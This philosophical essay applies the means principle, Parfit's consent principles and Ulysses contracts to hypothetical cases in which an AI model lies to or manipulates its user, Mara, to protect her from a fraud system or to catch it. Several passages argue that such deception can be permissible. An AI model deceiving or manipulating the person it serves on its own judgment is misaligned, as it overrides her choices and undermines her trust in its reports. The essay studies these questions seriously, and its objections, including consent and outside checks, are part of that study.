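Walen tries to explain why the means principle is true by distinguishing the kinds of claim people have on an agent. In the version he set out in *Transcending the Means Principle* (2014), a claim is "restricting" if respecting it as a right would make others worse off than they would be in the claimant's absence. The man on the side track has a restricting claim. If the bystander had to respect it as a right, the five would have to die because he happened to be there. The heavy man's claim isn't restricting, because without him the bystander couldn't have stopped the trolley anyway. Walen argues that restricting claims must be substantially weaker than non-restricting ones, since otherwise people could burden others excessively just by being present.

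That version has the same difficulty with Mara as Quong's test, because we again have to imagine that she is absent. Walen has since revised it. *In Defense of Patient-Centered Theories of Deontology* (Walen 2021) starts from an agent's "toolkit", the things she may treat as hers to use. Other people's property claims, including claims over their own bodies, count against putting something in the toolkit, and the "empowering" claims of people in need count in favor. The trolley company's switch enters the bystander's toolkit because five lives depend on it and the company loses almost nothing. The heavy man's body stays out because using it would kill him. Restricting claims apply only afterwards and limit what she may do with the tools she has. The man on the side track has a restricting claim, but the five people's claims to be saved outweigh it.

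In Relay, the assistant needs Mara's word as a tool. Walen allows that a person may enter someone else's toolkit without her consent if the burden on her is relatively small and the benefit to others is great. A mistaken belief about her bank's paperwork harms Mara very little, and the $40,000 at stake is all her savings. If her own need can count as other people's would, Relay is probably permissible.

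Quong could reach that conclusion only through his exception for duty. He accepts that we have a right to be rescued when rescuing us is easy, so Mara may have a duty to bear small burdens for other people. That duty might help justify the inconvenience in Decoy, but it doesn't justify Relay unless she can owe such a duty to herself.

Walen also distinguishes which harms to an owner count against putting something in the toolkit. A doctor may not take a man's drugs to save five patients if the man needs all the drugs to live. But Walen thinks the bystander may borrow a tool from the man on the side track and use it to turn the trolley towards him. The cases differ in how tightly the owner's death is connected to the use of his property. We can imagine the trolley hitting somebody else instead, with the borrowing having only a slight effect on the tool's owner, so his death doesn't strengthen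 his claim over the tool. If he needed the tool at that moment to open his oxygen tank, the connection would be tight and the bystander would have to leave it alone.

Suppose that Mara, believing in the audit, delays a legitimate payment and loses the deposit on a flat. If she had passed on the story, a neighbour could have lost a deposit instead, so the loss is only loosely connected to the use of her word. The assistant should weigh it against her savings as a side effect. In Scare, the connection is close, because the assistant can't use her fear without her being afraid. Her claim would be very strong if a weak heart made terror dangerous for her. It is weaker if her heart is ordinary and the harm is a week of worry, and Walen's view might then permit Scare too.

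His treatment of tools also gives a better answer than Quong's when the assistant posts the Crossfire notice in Mara's account. Borrowing her account as a noticeboard places almost no burden on her, and her being misled is only loosely connected to the borrowing, since the same notice could have misled a visitor to the account.

However, Walen treats restricting claims as weak because honoring them burdens other people. If only Mara's savings are at stake in Crossfire, honoring her claim not to be misled would burden only her, so the assistant can't tell her that she is being unfair to anyone. The assistant could point to the hostile system's other victims, who also benefit when that system loses its connection, but then it would no longer be defending what it does in Crossfire as something done for her.

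Relay raises a similar difficulty for the other half of Walen's theory. The heavy man's claim over his body is strong because people shouldn't have to serve as tools for the welfare of others, whereas Mara's word serves her own welfare. Walen's deeper reason for respecting such claims is that each person has their own life to lead. This still applies to Mara, because in Relay the assistant decides what she will do with her word. But it supports a complaint about who gets to decide, and the size of the benefit doesn't obviously answer that complaint.

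## When the person used is also the person protected

A surgeon who amputates an unconscious patient's crushed leg to save her life inflicts a serious harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses amputation to show that people can cause harm as a means to a good end and still have a proper attitude to the harm, since surgeons can regret the disability they cause. Nobody complains that this surgeon used his patient, and consent can't be the reason, because she didn't give it.

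But a life is worth much more than a leg, so perhaps there is a special objection to harmful use here and the benefit outweighs it. To find out, we need to compare two acts that do the same harm and the same good. Suppose that either of two operations would repair an unconscious patient's heart. In one, the surgeon uses a vein from her leg. In the other, he uses an artificial graft, which requires a drug that destroys the same vein. If use counted against an act even when it was for the victim's own sake, he should choose the artificial graft, even if it was slightly less likely to work. That seems wrong, because he should choose whichever operation is better for her.

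If the vein came from another patient who had not agreed to give it, we would object strongly. So the reasons behind the means principle may apply only when one person bears a burden for another's benefit.

### Available for someone's purposes

When an agent harms people as a side effect, he puts his goal ahead of the harm. Quinn objects that an agent who harms people by using them also treats them as if they existed "then and there for his purposes", a phrase Reibetanz quotes. She calls this the user attitude, and describes it as seeing people simply as tools and not as beings with purposes of their own.

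Reibetanz adds, as Quinn does not, that when we benefit people as a means to our own ends, we normally help them with their purposes too, so we needn't regard them as existing only for ours. This fits Relay, where the assistant presumes that it may use Mara's word, but does so to save money that she has her own plans for. Similarly, a friend who takes your car keys to drive you to hospital after you collapse presumes that he may use your car, but hardly that you exist for his purposes.

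Suppose the company that built the assistant wants to prevent fraud only because complaints are expensive. Mara's safety is then a means to the company's profit, and the user attitude may be present even though she gains just as much. But the same attitude would lie behind an honest warning from that assistant, and it would be absurd to call the warning wrong. Reibetanz bases her objection to Quinn on cases like this. In one, a surgeon refuses to take a patient's organs to save five others, but only because a senior colleague is watching and he wants a promotion. He is still right to leave the patient alone, despite his unattractive motives.

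Reibetanz also considers a reading of Quinn on which the wrong lies in how we treat people, not in our attitude toward them. On this reading, we treat people badly if we involve them in our purposes without giving them an opportunity to consent. Relay plainly does this to Mara. Reibetanz objects that the reading would also make it wrong to benefit people as a means without giving them that opportunity, which she finds implausible. She seems right about people who can't be asked, like the surgeon's patient. She is less obviously right about someone who is awake and whom the agent has decided not to ask. If a gallery owner secretly enters your painting in a competition to publicize his gallery, and you win, you benefit but may still be annoyed. But your complaint is that he didn't ask you, and it would be much the same if he had done it purely out of kindness.

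### Serving someone else's goal

*Response to Blumenson* (Tadros, 2015) describes the means principle as a constraint on using some people for the good of others. In his earlier book, *The Ends of Harm*, Tadros made the principle central to a theory of punishment and traced it to our "right to set ends for ourselves". That phrase appears in *Why We Shouldn’t Reject Conflicts* (Steinhoff, 2014), a critique of the book. On Tadros's view, using a person's body against her will is closely related to forcing her to work for a goal she hasn't chosen.

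In one of Tadros's examples, a bear is chasing you. I could save you by setting off an explosion, but it would start a landslide that would crush my arm. Tadros thinks I don't have to do it. A principle that required me to save others even when doing so would injure me this badly would make me an object of their ends, because I would have to harm myself for their sake.

Nothing like this seems to happen to Mara in Relay. The end is that she keeps her savings, which she will spend herself. By Tadros's description, the constraint doesn't apply, because nobody is using her for the good of others. Walen notes that Tadros regards the principle as a kind of multiplier on the significance of a harm, not an absolute bar, so we may kill one person to save a million. In the choice between the two heart operations, the principle appears to add no weight to the harm.

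In another respect, Relay fits Tadros's explanation better than the usual examples do. A man thrown off a bridge to stop a trolley doesn't do anything for the people on the track, whereas Mara brings up the audit herself and answers questions about it. The assistant has therefore made her work for its goal in a fairly literal sense. If the goal had been a stranger's safety, Relay would look a lot like forced service. Since the goal is her own safety, it is closer to tricking someone into posting a letter that will save their house.

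### Whether the goal is hers

The patient on the operating table presumably wants to live and would say so if she woke up. But if the assistant asks Mara this evening what she wants, she will say she wants to send the money. The assistant believes that she really wants more savings and is mistaken about how to get them. That is an interpretation made by a system that is about to lie to her, and she has no chance to correct it.

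This interpretation is safe for Mara as we have described her, because she would drop the plan if she knew what the investment was.

In a different version of the story, Mara half suspects that her friend is a fraud. She has been lonely for years, and the conversations have meant a great deal to her. She has decided that she would rather lose $40,000 than turn her back on someone who might be a real friend. Keeping the money is no longer her goal, or at least she has chosen to put something else first. If the assistant uses Relay on this Mara, it makes her serve an end she has rejected. Tadros's explanation then applies almost as well as if the savings belonged to a stranger. Quinn's does too, because the assistant treats her word as something it may use to further its own idea of how she should live.

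This is the best reply to the suggestion that using people for their own good cannot wrong them. It also shows that the size of the benefit does little to determine whether someone is wronged, since the lonelier Mara keeps the same $40,000 as the original Mara.

### Use or paternalism

The lonelier Mara could make two different complaints to the assistant, that it used her and that the decision was hers. The second is about paternalism, which means overriding someone's choices for their own good.

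The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses doctors who assume that a quicker death would be a mercy for a dying patient. If the patient agrees, her death is a benefit to her and double effect doesn't apply. If she disagrees, perhaps because she is looking forward to another visit from her family, the doctor's compassion doesn't override her preference. The encyclopedia calls the assumption that she would welcome an earlier death "unduly paternalistic". It doesn't describe the doctor as using her, which would be an odd description of the case.

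We can test the two complaints on the heart operations. This time the patient is awake, understands her condition and refuses surgery, but the surgeon sedates her and operates anyway. She would be furious that he operated, whichever operation he chose. It would be strange if she were less angry about the artificial graft because he didn't use her vein.

Similarly, suppose the assistant gets rid of the lonelier Mara's friend by the method in Crossfire, which doesn't use her. She has still lost the friend without any say in it, and she would probably be about as angry as after Relay. Most of her complaint about Relay must therefore be about paternalism, though perhaps not all of it. In Relay she drove her friend away herself, by repeating something she believed, and she might well find that harder to forgive. The heart patient has no such grievance, since she was asleep. But Mara's grievance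 about her own part in it seems less serious than having no say in the decision.

It matters in practice whether she objects to paternalism or to being used. The objection to paternalism also applies to Crossfire and to a frozen bank account, but the objection to being used doesn't. The assistant can also answer the charge of paternalism in a way that doesn't answer the charge of use. If you grab the man's arm before he walks onto the collapsing bridge, you can tell him that he never chose to fall. The assistant can say the same to the original Mara, who never chose to give her savings to criminals, but not to the lonelier Mara, who had considered that possibility and accepted it. And if someone has tricked a woman into carrying messages for the benefit of strangers, pointing out that she was badly informed doesn't answer her complaint that she was used.

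Our argument also has no premise about paternalism. Premise (4) is that harmful use is wrong, and a reader could accept this and still think that we may overrule people for their own good whenever we like. To cover the lonelier Mara, the argument would need another premise, roughly that nobody may override a competent adult's informed decision about her own affairs for her own sake. Because it covers only informed decisions, this premise would not rule out what the original Mara's assistant did. The original Mara can still object that the assistant deceived her, but neither use nor paternalism explains much of that objection.

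### When other people gain

Decoy raises the opposite problem. The assistant's lie to Mara is not paternalistic, because it lies for the sake of the other victims. Quinn's and Tadros's explanations both apply in full.

Mara may care about those other people, but that isn't enough to make the plan hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. The philosopher Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else had shoved him onto it, we would certainly say that person intended the harm to him. The soldier might love his comrades equally in both cases, but only in the first has he chosen to sacrifice himself for their safety.

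For Tadros, Mara's duties, as well as her consent, could justify using her. He holds that a person loses the right not to be used for an end only if she has a duty to serve that end, or would have one if she were able to pursue it. He thinks enforceable duties to help others are quite extensive, but they are tied to particular ends. If I have promised to deliver a television to your house, I must drive there, but you may not make me drive the same distance for some other purpose. The burden must also be proportionate to the end. Tadros thinks that if a man has killed one of your children, you may kill him if that is the only way to protect another of them, but you may not kill him for fun.

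Mara has done nothing wrong, so any duty she has in Decoy must be the ordinary duty to help when helping is easy. Suppose the bank has locked her savings, so she risks only a wasted evening, and another evening of chatting would save forty people from ruin. She plausibly has a duty to keep chatting, but she might be unable to do it knowingly because she would give herself away. Tadros's clause about people who would have a duty if they were able seems to cover this. If so, the lie makes her do what she would have had a duty to do if she could hide what she knew.

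The assistant should be suspicious of such a convenient result. Tadros accepts that offenders may deserve different treatment if some have already discharged their protective duties in other ways. If Mara would hand over her chat history and investigators could trace the system from it, she could discharge her duty without anyone deceiving her. Also, her savings are not locked in the original Decoy, and it is hard to believe that she owes it to strangers to risk all her savings.

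Sometimes a lie would protect both the user and other people. Suppose Mara has already sent the hostile system $500. If the assistant lies to keep her talking for one more evening, investigators will recover her $500 and save forty other people $20,000 each. The assistant could truthfully say it was protecting her, but that description would be incomplete. If it would never have lied to her just to recover the $500, then it is using her to save the others $800,000.

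On Tadros's view, the two gains don't work in the same way. Mara may have a duty to help save other people's money, but she has no duty to recover her own $500, which she can write off if she wants to. So her gain can't create a duty she doesn't otherwise have, but it can reduce the burden of helping. Tadros reasons similarly about victims of crime. He thinks we may require them to leave punishment to the state. He says that this usually isn't a burden on them, and that the protection they get from a system of punishment more than makes up for any burden there is. If giving up the evening is a very small burden for Mara and she gets $500 back, it is easier to believe that she has a duty to spend the evening helping.

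If her savings are unlocked, she has a one-in-ten chance of losing $40,000. That costs her $4,000 on average, so even with the $500 she is $3,500 worse off. The assistant would have to show that she owes the other victims that much. It would also have to explain why it may enforce the debt, since Tadros mostly discusses what a state may do to people who have committed crimes.

### Whether use is especially bad at all

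If Quinn and Tadros are right, using Mara for other people's sake needs a special justification that using her for her own sake mostly doesn't. Steinhoff thinks their explanations fail even when other people gain.

Steinhoff changes Tadros's story about the bear. In his version, my father can save you by setting off the explosion, and he will do so unless he sees me standing where the landslide will hit. If I wave, he will see me and stop. Steinhoff argues that requiring me to stand still would make me sacrifice myself for you just as much as requiring me to set off the explosion would. So if our right to set our own ends protects us from having to serve other people, it also counts against having to accept harm that is only a side effect of helping them. Suppose Mara spots the false notice in Crossfire and could delete it, but other victims' safety depends on its staying up. If she has to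 leave it there, she is serving their ends by doing nothing.

Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, reports that Steinhoff surveyed the explanations philosophers give for double effect and found none of them convincing. Against Quinn, he imagines a villain who will kill ten children unless you slap the man next to you. If you slap him, you have used him, but you needn't think that he exists for your purposes. You can believe that he has a right not to be slapped, that ten lives outweigh it, and that you owe him an apology. You could believe the same if the villain had demanded only that you sweep your hand through the air, and the man's face was in the way. Steinhoff adds that people usually think it worse to suffer in vain, so it is odd to count a harm's usefulness against it.

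His objection to Tadros is that someone whose body stops a trolley hasn't adopted anybody's goals. That objection is weak against Decoy, because the plan there depends on what Mara decides to do. His objection to Quinn does apply, since an assistant could carry out Decoy with regret and tell Mara everything afterwards.

Moschella answers that double effect looks arbitrary only because critics have removed it from the natural law theory it belongs to. In that theory, when we choose something, even as a means, we will it. We treat it as good and see not getting it as a failure, which isn't true of a side effect we merely accept. She also argues that nobody could obey an absolute rule against damaging good things as a side effect. For example, if she spends the evening working on a paper instead of dining with friends, she does some damage to the friendship.

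This explanation concerns what a choice does to the person who makes it. Unlike the others, it doesn't depend on who gains, so it would apply to Relay as much as to Decoy. Moschella's list of basic goods, which we may never intentionally damage, includes knowledge. If misleading Mara damages that good, misleading her would be wrong even if done to save her.

However, the theory must also permit amputation, even though health is on the list too. Moschella's narrow account of intention could help. She thinks a soldier who jumps on a grenade intends to absorb the blast, not to die, even if his death is almost certain. Likewise, a surgeon could intend to remove a crushed leg without intending to disable anyone. But this account would also revive the assistant's excuse that it intended Mara's belief in the audit, not her error. It is hard to see how the account could excuse the surgeon but not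 the liar. It is also unclear whether an AI system has a will that its choices could shape.

A more modest and probably better answer to Steinhoff is to accept his method and look at the results. Moschella reports that he sees no difference in permissibility between cases that differ only in the agent's intention. So we can compare two versions of Decoy. In both, the assistant posts the false reassurance where Mara and the hostile system can read it, she keeps chatting, and her savings are equally at risk. In one, the system stays online because she is still talking to it. In the other, it stays online because it has read the reassurance and thinks nobody suspects it, and it would have stayed even if she had stopped talking.

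Mara seems to have a somewhat stronger complaint in the version where the plan needed her to stay in danger. If we change both versions so that the trace saves only her own money, the difference seems to disappear, as it did with the two heart operations. These are reactions to invented cases, and Steinhoff would presumably not share the first reaction. Someone who agrees with him should reject premise (4), but could still object to Decoy because it is a lie that puts Mara's savings at risk for other people's benefit.

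## Consent that cannot be asked for without spoiling the protection

Part of premise (3) is that Mara has not consented. In Scare and Relay she hasn't, since nobody asked her. But the assistant couldn't have asked without ruining its plan, and we don't usually blame rescuers for not asking a question that would have made the rescue impossible.

### Deadly Knowledge

Parfit describes a case of this kind. You ask me whether Grey committed a certain murder. He did, and unless I lie, you will come to believe it. You couldn't hide that belief from Grey, who would then kill you to protect himself.

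The case is part of his reply to an argument suggested by Korsgaard's and O'Neill's remarks about possible consent:

(a) It is wrong to treat people in any way to which they cannot possibly consent.

(b) People cannot possibly consent to being deceived or coerced.

Therefore deception and coercion are always wrong.

Parfit first points out that surgeons rightly operate on unconscious people, who can't consent to anything. Korsgaard might answer that a conscious patient could agree to the same operation, but that deception by its nature rules out consent, because I couldn't deceive you if you knew I was trying to.

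Parfit uses Deadly Knowledge to respond to that answer. If I told you the truth and Grey killed you, you could complain as you died that I should have lied. I couldn't defend myself by saying that I had no way to deceive you with your consent. You would have agreed to the lie if you could, just as the patient would have agreed to the operation. Parfit calls this obstacle a "merely technical problem". If you could erase chosen memories, I could explain the danger and get your permission, and you could then forget our conversation and believe the lie. He thinks he would be a "moral idiot" to call the lie wrong just because people lack this ability.

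He says much the same about coercion. Before anaesthetics, people agreed in advance that surgeons could use force on them during a painful operation. Most of us would also vote for a law that forces everyone, ourselves included, to pay taxes.

The later version, in which a witness unknowingly passes your lie on to the criminal Brown, matches Relay almost step by step. In both, the person in danger sincerely repeats a falsehood to whoever is threatening her, and her sincerity protects her in a way that a knowing lie could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs the case with one in which you lie to your sister-in-law, who can't keep a secret, about where you'll be while you prepare your wife's surprise party. It suggests that such lies may seem innocent because the person deceived can share your end.

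### If Mara could forget

Suppose Mara could erase chosen memories. The assistant tells her that her friend is a fraud, asks permission to deceive her about an audit, and offers to let her forget the conversation. If she believes the warning about her friend, she doesn't need the lie, because she can just not send the money, and she would be foolish to forget the fact that protects her. If she doesn't believe it, she will see no reason to give permission.

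The truth would save Mara if she accepted it, unlike in Deadly Knowledge, where the truth would get you killed. The obstacle is that she and the assistant disagree about the facts, which is not merely a technical problem.

We can change Relay to make the match closer. Suppose the hostile system also holds private photographs of Mara and will publish them if it suspects she has seen through it. She is bad at hiding what she knows, so a true belief about her friend would now harm her. If Mara understood this, she would probably be glad to believe in the audit for an evening, and the lie would be hard to object to. The same change doesn't make the manipulation in Scare easier to defend, because a woman terrified of losing her home can't hide her fear either.

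The original analogy is weaker still if Mara has already heard an honest warning, thought about it and said that the assistant is wrong, because the unconscious patient hasn't expressed a view. Mara has answered the question of what to do with her money, though she hasn't refused to be deceived, since nobody mentioned deceiving her. If the assistant turns to Relay an hour later, it does so because it didn't accept her answer.

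But Mara's reason for rejecting the warning matters. A patient might come round briefly, say, "Leave the leg alone, it isn't broken," and pass out again. If the X-ray shows a fracture, the surgeon can learn little from her words about what she would want. Similarly, Mara may reject the warning only because her friend has told her that the assistant is faulty. Or she may, like the lonelier Mara, reject it because she would rather take the risk than lose the friend.

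The assistant can find out which it is without giving anything away by asking, "If your friend did turn out to be a fraud, would you want me to have stopped you?" The original Mara will say that of course she would, but that there is nothing to worry about. The lonelier Mara may say no. Her answer is better evidence of what she really wants than the assistant's own guess, but even a yes isn't permission to lie, since someone who wants to be stopped may still care how it is done.

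### Three principles of consent

According to Parfit, Korsgaard and O'Neill read Kant as accepting the Choice-Giving Principle, that it is wrong to deny people the opportunity to choose how we treat them. Parfit thinks this principle is too permissive when I have no means of contacting you. I can then neither give you a choice nor deny you one, so the principle would let me treat you in ways I know you would refuse. The Veto Principle covers such cases, because under it, it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they do not consent, or would not consent if they had the opportunity.

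He considers both principles clearly false. In a case he calls Earthquake, you and a stranger named Black are trapped in slowly collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. They may save Black without your consent. I also don't need your consent to marry the person you love, or to recommend that a publisher turn down your book. When an act affects several people, we can't let each of them decide what we do. There may be nothing they would all accept, and then the principles imply that whatever we do is wrong.

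Parfit prefers the Rational Consent Principle, under which it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally consent to. Someone who says "I can't possibly consent to that proposal" normally means she has decisive reasons to refuse, not that nobody gave her the chance. He adds that Kant's clearer examples are attacks on people's freedom and property, whose victims often know what is happening to them.

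Parfit uses "could rationally" to mean what people could rationally choose if they knew all the relevant facts. In Earthquake, you could rationally agree to lose your leg, because dying is so much worse. If Black is young and has a good life ahead of her, she could not rationally agree to die to save your leg, so saving Black is the only option acceptable to you both. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent* (2011), a blog post on the first lecture, concludes that, on this account, whether an act is right depends on its rationality and not on whether someone could veto it.

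This principle favors the assistant. If Mara knew everything, she could rationally agree to have a false belief about an audit for a day. She could agree just as easily to the notice in Crossfire, so the principle doesn't support the idea that using her is worse than misleading her as a side effect. Parfit accepts the same result when lives are at stake. He thinks a person whose death would save five others has no reason to prefer dying as a side effect to dying as a means.

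The principle might even require the assistant to lie. If Mara, knowing all the facts, could not rationally consent to its staying honest while she loses all her savings, its honesty would be wrong. But perhaps she could rationally prefer an assistant that never lies to her, even if she loses her savings, because she can rely on it for the rest of her life.

Parfit sees that his principle can be very demanding. If you must choose between saving your own leg and saving Black's life, Black may be unable to consent rationally to your saving the leg, and then you ought to give up the leg. The same may hold if the leg is your child's. According to *Parfit, Humanity and Consent III* (2011), his later treatment of examples again suggests that the principle may be too demanding. In the lectures he offers a weaker version, in which the impossibility of rational consent counts strongly against an act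 but other considerations can outweigh it.

### When an act affects only one person

Parfit concedes that people may find the principle too paternalistic when an act affects only one person. They may think we should then treat her only as she chooses, even if her choice is irrational. He promises to return to such cases, but the lectures move on to conflicts between people, and the weaker version is the closest he comes to an answer.

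Suppose Mara orders the transfer and her bank knows about the fraud. She couldn't rationally consent to the transfer if she knew the facts, so the original principle implies that the bank must refuse. The weaker version helps a little, because it allows that respect for her instructions might sometimes justify carrying them out. But neither version supports someone who complains that her protector overruled her, as long as she could rationally have agreed to what the protector did.

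The lonelier Mara has this complaint. Parfit believes that the facts often give us sufficient reason to pursue either of two conflicting aims. On that view, she could rationally choose either to keep her savings or to stay loyal to someone who might be a friend. Because she could rationally consent to either outcome, the principle allows the assistant either to trick her or to leave her alone. That leaves the decision to the assistant, but her complaint is that the decision was hers to make.

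The Veto Principle deals with her better. Parfit's main counterexamples to it involve other people with interests of their own, such as Black, or the person you both want to marry, so they show little about a case in which only Mara's savings are at stake. The principle does need a charitable reading, on which we consider what people would say only when we can't ask them. Otherwise it would forbid surgery on unconscious patients. On that reading, it permits the lie in Deadly Knowledge and forbids tricking the lonelier Mara. For the original Mara, the result depends on whether having the opportunity to consent requires knowing the facts.

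The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Paul Formosa's proposal, which tries to keep the requirement of actual consent while allowing exceptions. On this view, using someone without their consent is not mere use if they aren't competent to give it, or if reason requires them to give it, perhaps to preserve their life. Mara is competent. Reason may well require her to keep her savings away from criminals, but it hardly requires her to agree to be given a false belief about her bank when heeding the warning would protect her savings just as well.

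### Whose consent counts

A sceptic may say that hypothetical consent adds nothing here. If Mara would agree to the lie because it saves $40,000 and causes only a small error, we can weigh the money against the error without imagining her agreement.

That often seems right, but not always. Suppose two unconscious patients have the same wound and need the same transfusion, but one carries a card refusing blood on religious grounds. The doctor should treat them differently because of what each would say if asked.

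Mara may have something like that card. Perhaps she has told her daughter for years, "If I ever fall for one of these, stop me however you can." Or perhaps, after a marriage full of well-meant lies, she has often said she would rather lose money than have anyone fool her for her own good again. Such remarks can show whether a lie fits what she cares about most. But we also want consent to let her make the final decision, and she can do that only if somebody asks her.

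It also matters which Mara we consult. The hostile system gave the original Mara false beliefs, and we can imagine correcting those. But suppose it has spent three months changing what she wants. It encouraged a quarrel with her sister, praised her for dropping old friends and became the only one she talks to. She would now send the money even if she learned that the friend was software run by criminals, because she can't bear to lose the conversations. The fraudsters caused this Mara's loneliness, whereas the lonelier Mara was already lonely when they found her.

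Before the attack, the thought of sending the money would have horrified her, but now she would refuse any help. Her later judgment will depend on whether the assistant's lie works. If it does and she makes up with her sister, she will probably be grateful. If it doesn't, she may say for years that those were the best months of her life and worth the money.

Relying on Mara's later approval is a problem because the approval is partly a product of the intervention it is supposed to justify, and an assistant that is good at persuasion could arrange for her to be grateful. Her approval also comes too late to be permission. She can forgive the assistant or say that it owes her nothing, but she can't stop what it has already done. Her approval is still useful as evidence, provided she knows the whole story. If most users were furious when they learned how their assistants had protected them, developers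 should conclude that the assistants had misjudged what people would accept.

No one had interfered with Mara three months ago, but that alone doesn't give her earlier self authority over her present one, because people also change for good reasons. A woman who falls in love with a real man may lend him money that her earlier self would have refused him. An assistant that always sided with the earlier self would wrongly intervene in relationships like hers.

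The difference presumably lies in how her desires changed. One test is whether Mara's attachment would survive her learning how it arose, including that the hostile system had encouraged the quarrel with her sister to isolate her. Her present refusal doesn't count for much if the attachment would fade. If it would survive, the assistant can still argue that she has this desire only because of the fraud, but people owe many of their desires to bad luck or bad company. That looks like a weak reason to trick her, though anyone who has watched a relative in this state may disagree. The surest way to find out is to tell her how the attachment arose, which is a reason to try that first.

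### Permission in advance

Even if the assistant can't ask Mara now, it could have asked her when she first set it up. It might have offered her a setting that let it mislead her in order to stop a fraud.

Parfit discusses advance consent in replying to the philosopher Ingmar Persson, who objects that nobody could rationally consent to being treated in some way without their consent, so the Rational Consent Principle seems to amount to the Veto Principle. Parfit replies that we should ask whether people could rationally have consented beforehand without being able to withdraw that consent later. Patients could do so before painful surgery because they knew that pain would distort their judgement. In Earthquake, you could tell the rescuers to save Black even if you later change your mind about losing a leg, since it might be dangerous for them to stop halfway. Changing your mind would not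 make losing the leg much worse, but whether someone consents to sex at the time greatly affects the nature of the act, so people could seldom rationally give such advance consent to it.

A false belief about an audit is like the leg in this respect. If Mara agreed to such lies in January but would rather not hear one in June, her change of mind hardly makes the lie worse for her. Using a trick to drive away her friend is different, because how bad that is for her depends on how attached to the friend she has become.

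Arrangements like this are often called Ulysses contracts. In Homer's story, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. People with bipolar disorder sometimes write similar instructions, asking their doctors to treat them during a future manic episode even if they refuse at the time.

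Mara would need to limit what she permits. If she lets the assistant protect her "by any means", she has agreed to Scare and to a story about her grandson being in hospital. She could instead let it give her false information only about banking procedures, only when she is about to send more than $5,000 to someone she has never met and two honest warnings have failed, and only if it tells her the truth within two days. This would cover Relay but not Scare. It also wouldn't cover Decoy, which protects strangers, though she might agree to that separately. Her permission need not spoil the lie, because she doesn't know when it will come or exactly what it will be. People can similarly agree to join a drug trial without knowing whether they will get the placebo. But having given this permission, she may not believe her bank the next time it really does audit transfers.

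Dislodge is much harder to authorise. Mara could limit her permission to her beliefs about investments, but if the assistant can weaken those without her noticing, it may also be able to weaken her doubts about the permission. She could rule that out in the contract, but it isn't clear how she would check whether the assistant complied.

The terms for withdrawing the permission are also hard to set. If she can cancel it whenever she likes, the hostile system only has to persuade her to change a setting. But a permission she can never cancel binds her for good to a decision she made on the day she installed some software, even if she has since become the lonelier Mara and thought hard about the risk. A week's delay before cancellation takes effect would stop a hurried fraudster but not one who has already spent months on her. She might do better to name someone she trusts, such as her daughter,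 who must speak to her before the permission lapses.

Someone also has to decide when the permission applies. Doctors can look for signs of mania, and Ulysses told his crew which island to watch for. In Mara's case, the assistant itself would decide that she was under attack and then deceive her based on that judgment. If it were wrong, she would have trouble noticing, so somebody else should probably check the evidence before it lies. The contract also lets the hostile system truthfully tell Mara that her assistant has permission to lie to her, and argue that she therefore has no reason to believe its warnings.

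Even informed and voluntary agreement can be unfair. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rich man offers to send a poor mother's children to excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She may understand the offer perfectly and accept it without coercion, yet he still seems to be just using her. A company that sold a cheap assistant only to people who let the assistant deceive them would be doing something far milder, but it would rely on the same kind of pressure. If the company put the permission on page thirty of its terms of service, most users wouldn't know they had given it.

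Ulysses, unlike Mara in Relay, knew all along that he was tied up. If Mara is willing to bind herself in advance, she could agree to a two-day hold on large transfers to strangers, which she would notice and could complain about while it lasted. She would then need to authorise lies only where a hold can't protect her, for example because she might pay in cash, or because the hostile system would publish her photographs if it guessed that she knew.

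## What self-defence allows against bystanders, and whether the user is one

If Mara has given no permission, the assistant needs another justification. People who defend themselves or others face a similar problem when stopping an attack would harm someone who isn't attacking. Philosophers usually begin with a simpler case, in which you are about to die and can save yourself only by killing an innocent person.

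### Three ways to survive at a bystander's expense

In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) describes three ways of killing a bystander to save your own life. In the first, a villain has sent a trolley towards you, and you can turn it onto a track where a bystander is standing, so that he dies instead. In the second, you can stop the trolley only by shooting a heavy man on a footpath above the track, whose falling body will crush its mechanism. In the third, a villain is shooting at you, and you can escape only across a bridge that holds one person. A man is already on it and will fall into the valley if you run across. Thomson calls these substituting a bystander, using one and riding roughshod over one.

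She thinks you may not do any of them. Everyone has a right not to be killed, and your being in danger doesn't take that right away from a man who had no part in causing the danger. But a driver who is trying to run you down with a truck is about to violate your right not to be killed, so he has no right not to be killed by you.

Thomson also denies that using a bystander is generally worse than killing him in other ways to save yourself. Suppose you work on a subway track and a train is coming. You could pull another workman out of an alcove and take his place, crush him to death by forcing your way in beside him, or push him in front of the train to stop it. She thinks these are equally bad. If you trample someone, you act as if he weren't there, which shows no more respect than using him does. She accepts that some uses are far worse, such as a starving prisoner eating a baby.

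If she is right, premise (4) is doubtful, and using Mara does not in itself make Relay worse than Crossfire. But the subway story may be a poor test of whether using someone makes a difference. In each ending, someone kills an innocent man to save one life, which may be so clearly wrong that a further objection to using him is hard to notice. The difference may appear only when more lives are at stake. Thomson herself thinks a third party may turn a trolley onto one person to save five, though not to save one, and that even five starving people may not eat the neighbours' baby. She doubts that theories about the agent's means can explain why the number matters. They may not need to if they can explain why a larger number justifies the killing in the trolley case but not in the other.

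### Deflecting a threat

Thomson thinks you plainly may not turn the trolley onto one bystander to save yourself, though fear might partly excuse you. McMahan (1994), in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, is less strict. He distinguishes redirecting an existing threat from creating a new one, and thinks redirecting is generally easier to justify. A victim's partiality towards herself may permit her to redirect a threat if the harm to the other person isn't too much greater than the harm she avoids. On this view, you might be allowed to turn the trolley but not to shoot the man on the footpath. McMahan also thinks you may generally duck a bullet that will then hit someone else, because you are only declining to shield him.

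If Mara doesn't pay and the fraudsters try somebody else, she has ducked the harm. Their system can run many conversations at once, so her escape may make little difference to who else it approaches. But if the assistant got rid of the system by telling it about a wealthy widower down the street, it would be redirecting the harm to him, like someone who turns the trolley.

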